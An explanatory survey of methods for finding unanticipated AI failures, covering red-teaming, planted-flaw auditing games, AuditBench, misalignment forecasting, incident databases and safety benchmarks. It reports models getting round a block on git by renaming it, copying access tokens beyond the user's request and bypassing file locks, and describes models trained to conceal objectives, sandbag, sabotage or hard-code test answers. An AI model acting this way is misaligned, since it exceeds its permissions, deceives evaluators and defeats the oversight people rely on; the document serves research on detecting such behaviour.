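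In red teaming, people or programs look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports six measures of its method's performance, including how quickly the method finds weaknesses, how new they are and how many of six threat categories they cover. None of these measures estimates how many weaknesses the method missed.

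A developer could cheaply get a rough estimate of what it has missed by having two red teams work separately and comparing their lists, or by counting the kinds of failure that turned up only once. It would need to interpret the result carefully, because automated red teams often build new attacks from ones that have already worked, so their attempts aren't a random sample. Two teams that use the same software will also tend to miss the same failures.

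## Open-ended search and planted-flaw tests on AI models

Red teams that work from a list of known threats mostly find more examples of those threats. Betley's team found emergent misalignment because they asked a model trained on insecure code about philosophy and boredom, questions that no list had included. Several search methods are designed to find surprising behaviour without specifying it in advance, so that such discoveries depend less on luck.

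When an open-ended search finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the search was poor. In a planted-flaw test, one group secretly puts a flaw into a model and another group looks for it. Because the first group knows what the flaw is, it can tell whether the search found it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used the same method when they removed branches from their own fault tree.

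### Red teaming without a target

In most red teaming, the tester starts with a forbidden result, such as instructions for a cyberattack, and tries to get the model to produce it. The tester can usually tell whether an attack has worked, but learns nothing about failures that nobody thought to forbid. In open-ended red teaming, testers discuss whatever they like with the model and report anything that seems wrong to them.

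OpenAI's "vibe checks" of the sycophantic GPT-4o were an informal open-ended search. A problem found this way has no name or score at first, so good results on prepared tests can easily outweigh it, as they did with GPT-4o.

Developers can also search records of real work. Anthropic and OpenAI run automated monitors on large amounts of internal use, and *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes some of what the monitors have caught. Claude Mythos 5 got around a security rule that blocked a program called git by giving the program another name. GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens, which work like digital keys, to another machine so that it could restart a stalled job. The user had asked it only to keep the job running.

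Lim and Neo call this overeagerness, because the model pursues the user's goal but does things a reasonable user wouldn't expect. Monitoring can reveal behaviour that nobody has written a test for, but only after it has happened on a real system, and outside researchers can't see the records.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants could submit any such task, whatever the cause of the failure. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules and the results.

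Each entry needed at least 300 examples, results from several sizes of GPT-3 and an argument for why the task mattered. The organizers then ran the task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case the results came from a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid people to check the answers to the winning tasks, because a quiz with its true and false labels swapped would almost certainly show inverse scaling.

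The contest drew 99 entries and 11 of them won prizes. In one winning task, a model reads ten examples in which every sensible bet wins and every foolish bet loses. It then reads about David, who had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of gaining $5, and who won. The bet's average value was

0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −$46.70

so David shouldn't have played. Small models answered more or less at random. Many larger ones had picked up the misleading pattern and consistently approved of the bet because it had paid off, much as people with hindsight bias do. In another winning task, larger models tended to overlook the word "not" in questions such as what a beagle is not a type of.

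All 11 winners received the lowest prize, $5,000. The organizers had also offered five prizes of $20,000 and one of $100,000, but no entry met the criteria. Many entries did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world. Some of the failures were also temporary. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 tasks, performance improved again in sufficiently large models.

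A contest brings in people with different ideas, which should reduce the shared blind spots that weaken merged lists. This one found new failures that were easy to check, though mostly small. Because every entry had to be a text-completion task with a measurable answer, the contest was unlikely to catch a failure that develops over a long conversation. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) later applied the same idea to the amount of computing a model does while answering, using tasks on which more computing makes the answers worse.

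### Automated auditors

Petri, a widely used auditing tool from Anthropic, has one AI model test another. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) explains that an auditor model receives a short instruction, invents a scenario, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the target model tries to use. A judge model then grades the conversation. According to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), Petri has 38 default scoring dimensions, and its developers meant it to show people a wide range of behaviour quickly.

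Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes a similar agent that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel. During checks on the Claude 4 models, the agent found what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state, in which long, open-ended conversations drifted into rapturous talk about spirituality. This may not be a hazard, but it is hard to imagine anyone listing it beforehand.

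These searches still depend on lists, because somebody writes the starting instructions and chooses what the judge will score. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that Petri's default instructions cover a fairly narrow set of scenarios, largely opportunities for serious sabotage. The auditor may happen to find something else, but it starts from what its designers were worried about.

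Capable models may also recognize an invented scenario as a test and behave differently. Lim and Neo tried to fix this by cutting off real coding sessions partway through and having the auditor continue each one as the user. A judge model compared these continued sessions with other real sessions and picked the continued session as more realistic 42% of the time. Untouched sessions scored 43% on the same test, and scenarios that Petri invented from scratch scored 29%. The target models voiced suspicion of being tested in only five of 900 audits.

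That makes the audits more believable, but Lim and Neo used them to measure behaviours they had already named, such as using a colleague's login details without permission or changing code when the user had only asked a question about it. Kimi K3 changed code in this way about twice as often as the model with the next-highest rate. It also kept bypassing file locks after written instructions prohibited it, while GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped.

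### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also search a model's internal activity for features they weren't expecting, usually with sparse autoencoders, and judge what each one represents from the text that activates it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature this way without needing to have one in mind beforehand. But they already knew that the model was misaligned, so they knew where to look.

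A model's written reasoning is easier to read. Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours that it is probably quite useful for detecting emergent misalignment in current models, because misaligned models often state their bad intentions there. But they don't always do so, and the reasoning of normal models can also be confusing.

### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

In March 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a hidden objective that its researchers had planted in a version of Claude. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the model tried to get high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, even when people would not like the result. The researchers had invented 52 biases and taught the model that these graders had them. One was that the graders scored recipes higher if they included chocolate, so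 the model had a reason to add chocolate whether or not it suited the dish. The researchers then trained the model to conceal its objective when anyone asked.

Four teams investigated without knowing the objective. Three had samples of the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it despite a long effort.

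The model sometimes revealed its hidden objective when it was asked to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, because the researchers had trained it to conceal the objective only when writing as the assistant. Sparse autoencoders also revealed features that became active when the hidden objective was influencing the model, even in response to innocuous questions.

Only one team was in the restricted group, so the game can't show how much of the difference was due to access rather than skill or luck. A replication gives some evidence that access matters. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same flaw in an open-weight Llama model and trained it to resist questioning. Afterwards, almost no conversation exposed the objective, and the trick with the user's message stopped working too.

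A single internal feature still activated whenever this model showed one of the biases, for instance by recommending a film for no reason. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects. An auditor who looked it up could easily have dismissed it as irrelevant, and the researchers weren't sure that finding it would have helped a team.

Anthropic later gave its original model to an AI investigator with tools for chatting, searching the training data and inspecting features. The investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many investigators and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These successes depended on both searching the data and inspecting features. Anthropic had also used this test while developing the investigator, so the results may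 overstate its ability. In a separate test, Anthropic's conversational agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious conversations to identify them.

### Sandbaggers and saboteurs

Later games also included normal models, so investigators could lose by raising false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute and two other organizations looked for sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Two of the five models were sandbaggers. The designers had given the other three odd but harmless habits as decoys, such as using too many double negatives.

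The investigators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, questioning the models and inspecting their internal activity. They identified one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three normal models. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved normal models, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

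Auditors did much better when the flawed models did not conceal their flaws. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two normal ones. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

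Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, but that evidence disappeared when it averaged thousands of results. Bowman found many of the incriminating examples by reading the conversations that scored highest for bizarre behaviour. That score works somewhat like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, except that it isn't always empty, because strange behaviour can raise the score before anybody has a name for it.

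### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A game with a few models can't show reliably which tools are best. For *AuditBench*, the researchers trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours planted using one of four training recipes. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It was told that each model had a hidden behaviour and could make ten guesses about what it was. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

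| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Having the model complete raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |

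The three best tools all had a helper model write a wide variety of prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. Tools for inspecting internal activity helped with only some models. When the planted behaviour was skepticism about AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successes from one to eight out of 16, but two of the tools with a helper each reached 15.

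Two of the planted behaviours resemble failures that the older taxonomies had partly or fully anticipated. One is sycophancy, which the investigator found in 17 of 64 attempts with ordinary chat and in 41 with Petri's summaries. The other is a form of reward hacking, in which the model writes code that merely stores the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder gave a good clue by surfacing features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one.

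Petri's summaries could also narrow the search. Investigators that read them questioned the model only about a third as often, and half used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. Investigators with the summaries found a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 for those without. Similarly, people who saw a pruned fault tree gave too little thought to what it left out.

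### What a clean audit is worth

Samuel Marks, who helped run the 2025 game, told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors fail to find a hidden goal, this will provide "some assurance". Planted-flaw tests help to show how much. Let p be the probability that a model has a hidden flaw before the audit, and d the probability that the auditors would find it. If they never raise false alarms, the probability of a flaw after they find nothing is

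P(flaw | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 20%. If auditors find three quarters of such flaws, a clean audit lowers the probability to about 6%. If they find 13%, as Anthropic's lone AI investigator did, it falls only to about 18%.

The value of d measured in a planted-flaw test may be an overestimate for natural flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's internal activity in ways that researchers can often interpret. A flaw that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. The success rate also depends on how the flaw is planted. In *AuditBench*, it averaged 51.3% for the easiest training recipe, which used documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% for the hardest, which used examples of the behaviour and stronger training in concealment.

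Investigators in these tests also have good reason to keep looking, because they know or strongly suspect that someone has planted a flaw. In a real audit, the model may have no serious flaws or several, and nobody can tell the auditors when they have finished.

The biggest difference is that somebody must think of a flaw before planting it. The investigators don't know what the flaw is, but their colleagues do, so it isn't an unknown unknown. Nobody would have planted emergent misalignment in a model in 2023, since nobody had thought of it. A high score on planted flaws is therefore good evidence that investigators can find the kinds of flaw researchers can imagine, and weaker evidence that they can find other kinds.

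In one respect, natural flaws may be easier to find than planted ones, because nobody has trained the model to hide them. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the models they deliberately trained to sandbag may be harder to detect than models that sandbag by accident. Betley's model openly said that AIs should enslave humans, so an automated auditor that asked it about many subjects would probably have caught it. The auditor would probably have missed the model that misbehaved only when a question mentioned fishing.

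### Forecasting misalignment from training data

All of these methods need a model that has already been trained. In *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tested whether AI can predict misalignment from the training data alone. Each question named a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure such as deception. The forecaster estimated the probability that the fine-tuning would make the failure clearly more common. The test had more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures.

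Chen and colleagues found the answers by fine-tuning the models. For each failure, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one bad option each, and had the model answer every question 20 times. They counted the failure as having emerged if the model chose bad options significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning would explain.

They scored the forecasts partly by AUROC, which stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Take one case at random in which the failure emerged and another in which it didn't. AUROC is the chance that the forecaster gave the first case the higher probability, with ties counting as half:

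AUROC = P(p₊ > p₋) + ½ P(p₊ = p₋)

Here p₊ is the forecast for the case in which the failure emerged, and p₋ is the forecast for the other case. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% and 30% to two cases in which a failure emerged, and 50%, 20% and 10% to three in which it didn't. Of the six possible pairs, only the 30% and 50% pair is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. Only the order matters, so a forecaster can get a perfect score even if all its probabilities are far too high.

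The test used the five most capable models, along with datasets that had not been used to develop the method. Frontier models that only read a description and a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that predicted how training would affect them did slightly worse than chance.

The method that Chen and colleagues developed reached 0.801. It combines four signals:

- how often the failure had emerged in other fine-tuning runs (α)
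- how consistently the data pushes a model toward that failure, in the judgement of an AI that reads it (γ)
- the data's strongest push toward any of the 16 failures (B)
- how often the model chose the bad options before fine-tuning (b)

A formula of the same type that Sharma and colleagues fitted to people's preferences turns these into a probability:

p = σ(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b)

The weights w come from the results for weaker models. The formula relies almost entirely on B, which fits the idea that narrow bad data gives a model a generally bad character. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.785 when given the same four signals, so most of the improvement in ranking came from the signals rather than the formula. But the formula's probabilities were more accurate.

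An AUROC of 0.801 is well above chance but not good enough to replace an audit. On a set of questions in which half the failures emerged, the method was right about 70% of the time. All the fine-tuning used 1,000 examples of good or bad answers, so the results may not carry over to training by trial and error, which is how coding agents learn to cheat.

Choosing a bad answer on a multiple-choice question is also different from behaving badly. Chen and colleagues used their signals to remove suspicious examples from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, models trained on the remaining data did at least as well as models trained on data filtered without the signals. But the advantage was too small to be clear in a Petri audit of GPT-4.1, where fine-tuning raised the misalignment score by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, with overlapping margins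 of error.

Removing examples one at a time could also miss harm that comes from combining them. The interview with Evans on 80,000 Hours describes a dataset of 90 facts about a person, each innocent by itself, that together matched Hitler's biography. A filter that checked each fact separately would be unlikely to remove any of them.

The forecasts cover 16 failures that researchers had already listed, including sycophancy and reward hacking, so the method can't name a new one. Chen and colleagues suggest predicting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, without saying which kind. They propose leaving some failures out when they develop the forecaster, then checking whether it still flags the data that causes them. That would be a fair test of whether it can warn of unlisted failures. For now, the broadest signal is the highest of the scores for the listed failures, so it might not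 rise for data that causes only a very different failure.

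## Checking risk lists against incidents, benchmarks and legal duties

People who write hazard lists can also find omissions by studying past harm. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository collect reports of such harm, which people submit and review by hand. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports automatically.

### The 2016 problems and real accidents

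In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) took three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had listed and found real cases that fit each one.

They chose two fatal crashes as examples of unsafe exploration. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognize a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to check on their operators but rarely used it, and investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida. The driver could have taken over but relied too heavily on the system. Both cars had a human supervisor, which is a standard safeguard, but the safeguard failed because of how people behaved.

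The example for scalable oversight was an IBM Watson system that cost a Texas cancer centre $62 million. Privacy laws blocked access to patients' records, so the system was trained on guidelines and journal articles. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines after a new drug did very well in a trial of 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

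Raji and Dobbe illustrate negative side effects with a lawsuit against Netflix, which had exposed subscribers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. They argue that companies sometimes harm other people knowingly, so a theory about designers' unintended mistakes is incomplete. They want researchers to study engineering practice and the people a system affects, and to test their categories on real cases.

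Raji and Dobbe picked cases that fitted the 2016 problems, so their exercise couldn't reveal a missing category. It did show that a case can fit a category even when the category's explanation leaves out much of the cause. All the cases also predate today's chatbots.

### What developers and researchers write about

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers and researchers describe with recorded incidents. The team began with 461,181 model cards, which describe models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those sections still contained the template's request to fill them in. After removing duplicates, the team had 2,863 risks.

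GPT-4o extracted the risks and sorted them into the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Its labels matched the researchers' labels on 84% of a sample of 50. The team then compared every mention of a risk on the cards, including duplicates, with the 967 entries then in the repository and with 869 incidents.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
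| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of what developers wrote concerned bias (44%) and technical failures (37%), which together accounted for about half of the incidents.

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. The evidence on malicious use is strong for developers but weaker for researchers, whose 17% is not far below 22%. A list can cover fraud with one good entry, and repeating that entry raises the percentage without filling a gap. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what each group prioritizes than of which categories it misses.

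Some entries were also too vague to help. One developer warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces". Producing realistic faces is a step toward a deepfake scam, but readers couldn't tell from the warning which harm to prevent.

### A classification of 499 incidents

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified incidents by hand. Two researchers started with categories from earlier taxonomies, practised on a random 10% of the cases, coded the rest separately and discussed every disagreement.

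The earlier lists covered types of harm well. Of the 41 types that Li and colleagues found, only one was missing from the work they had reviewed. This was "overburdening ecosystems", as when magazines closed their submission portals because AI-written stories were overwhelming the editors. This coverage is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because one of the earlier taxonomies had been tested on reported incidents. Coders may also tend to fit cases into the categories they start with.

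The earlier list of causes did worse because it dealt with engineering failures, while many incidents came from how people used systems that worked. Li and colleagues added categories for these incidents, for a total of 14 failure modes. Malicious use, often involving deepfakes, contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents. Hallucination, in which a model presents false claims as fact, contributed to 56, and weakness against adversarial prompts, such as jailbreaks, contributed to 19. Some harms required two failures. For example, false citations reached a court because a model invented them and a lawyer didn't check them.

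None of the 14 failure modes specifically describes sycophancy, reward hacking or emergent misalignment. Researchers had documented all three by the time the classification came out in May 2025, but someone relying on these incident records would have had little warning of them.

Most of the incidents harmed people who weren't using the AI system. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how generative AI differs from older systems, but the methods also differed, since the earlier team used language models to sort its cases.

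The coders sometimes had to guess how serious an incident was. In one case, a chatbot persuaded someone to euthanize a dog. The report didn't establish whether that was the wrong decision, so the coders assumed it was.

### Responses missing from an existing taxonomy

Lists of safety measures can have gaps too. MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy sorts 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into four categories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) compared the taxonomy with what people reportedly did after AI failures.

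They took 9,705 entries from the three incident databases, with one news article for each. GPT-5-mini extracted the responses and drafted categories, which the researchers compared by hand with MIT's. They added four:

- restricting a system, for example by switching off a feature
- action by courts, police and regulators
- compensation and limits on sales
- avoidance and denial

They also added two subcategories to MIT's existing categories. The additions accounted for 37% to 42% of all labels, depending on the database. One such response came after an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy and the airline had to compensate a passenger.

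Much of this gap comes from a difference in scope. The MIT taxonomy covers steps an organization can plan to reduce risk, so it excludes lawsuits by others and refusals to admit fault. It already included emergency shutdowns, so the first new category partly splits an existing one. Denial was also rare, accounting for 288 of about 24,000 labels.

Another AI model checked 375 of the extracted statements against the articles and judged 87% of them faithful. A bigger problem than extraction errors is that the percentages describe only public responses, such as lawsuits, because journalists usually can't see a company retraining its model.

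### What incident records cannot show

Press coverage also distorts how common different harms appear. Suppose journalists report one deepfake fraud in ten, but only one in 1,000 cases of a chatbot flattering someone into a bad decision. If there are 2,000 frauds and 10,000 cases of harmful flattery, a database built from press reports will contain 200 frauds and ten cases of flattery. Fraud will look 20 times as common as flattery, when it is actually one fifth as common.

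Slow harms are especially hard to find. Li and colleagues' two sources define an incident as a single event, so a gradual loss of skills or growing isolation rarely qualifies. Companies often have no duty to publish what they find in testing, and students and employees may hide their use of AI. The search for near-accidents at reactors had better data because the plants had filed thousands of reports.

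Incident records also come too late to prevent the first case of a failure, though they can help prevent later ones and expose gaps in a list. A hazard's absence from the records is weak evidence that it is unimportant, particularly if it would be rare and catastrophic.

### What 210 safety benchmarks look for

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, so the available benchmarks give some idea of which hazards researchers look for before harm occurs. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and sorted them by whether researchers were aware of a risk and whether they understood it.

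| Type of risk | Aware of it? | Understand it? | Example of a test | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Yes | Yes | Fixed prompts that measure offensive text | 170 |
| Known unknown | Yes | No | Automatic searches for new kinds of jailbreak | 33 |
| Unknown known | No | Yes | Tests on unfamiliar data, a well-studied problem that safety tests often neglect | 5 |
| Unknown unknown | No | No | Simulations in which AI agents interact and may do something unexpected | 2 |

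Only 72 of the benchmarks stated which risks they covered. Without such a statement, a developer can easily mistake a good score on one kind of risk for evidence of general safety.

The classification depends heavily on judgement. Two of the researchers practised on ten benchmarks, then the whole team divided the work and checked one another's decisions. They describe the exact counts as indicative. One of the two benchmarks in the last row is the set of model-written tests that produced the first measurements of sycophancy in 2022. Ajeya Cotra had described sycophantic models a year earlier, so another coder could reasonably have called sycophancy a known unknown.

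The count of two also doesn't measure how much open-ended searching goes on, because Yu and colleagues searched for papers with the word "benchmark" in the title or abstract. That search would miss many audits and red-teaming exercises. Benchmarks usually need fixed questions and a score, so they suit known failures better than unknown ones. The imbalance matters most if a developer relies on benchmarks alone.

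Benchmarks also provide little of what Kaplan and Garrick wanted in a table of risks. Of the 210, 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. Yu and colleagues suggest combining the scores with records of what people ask chatbots:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 80.6% of a benchmark's requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism. These scores look similar. But in a large collection of real conversations, 5.93% of requests were sexual and 0.79% were violent or extremist. The estimates are then

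(1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 ≈ 1.15%

(1 − 0.848) × 0.0079 ≈ 0.12%

so the model would comply with requests for sexual content nearly ten times as often. This assumes that it treats real requests like the benchmark's, and it ignores how harmful each reply is. The method can help developers set priorities among listed risks, but it can't estimate a risk that has no test.

### The European code's duty to look further

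The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A risk is systemic if it is specific to highly capable models, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread widely. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice from 2025 as one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text.

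The code names four risks that every developer who signs it must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

A developer that signs the code also commits to assessing more than the four named risks and must compile a longer list of its own. It starts from five very broad types of risk, such as risks to public health and to "society as a whole". It must then consider what it has learned from monitoring its models, from serious incidents and from near misses, and the code suggests incident databases as another source.

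The code also calls for open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This goes further than most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, but the duty applies only when a developer analyses a risk it has already identified. An open-ended search for signs of lost control might well find emergent misalignment, because the code counts misalignment with human values as a possible cause. The testing could still miss a hazard unrelated to any identified risk.

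The code's list of possible sources of risk is explicitly non-exhaustive. It includes "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", which roughly describes jailbreaks, but doesn't name sycophancy or reward hacking, although both were well known by then. A developer could include sycophancy as a threat to public mental health, which is one of the code's examples, but would first have to decide that the risk was systemic.

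Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the first draft, warned that work on the draft's chosen categories could draw resources from risks with better evidence. The incident studies partly support this objection, since deepfake fraud against individuals is common and doesn't clearly fit any of the four named risks. But counts of past incidents are a poor guide to rare disasters, so there is good reason to include biological weapons even if nobody has yet used AI to make one.

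Developers who sign the code must also report serious incidents. The code asks them to track relevant information beforehand, because it may be scattered or lost by the time they learn of an incident. Their reports could include failures that never reach the press. The code also requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and usually to versions with the fewest safeguards.

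The public has a harder time checking whether a developer has actually searched beyond the four named risks. Developers send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. METR's example safety framework, which is based on the code, includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. A company could copy that line without deciding who will do the testing or for how long.

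The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter also worried that the regulator might not keep up. They recommended reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to set up a foresight unit, because nobody there was responsible for tracking the latest AI research and working out how it affected the office.
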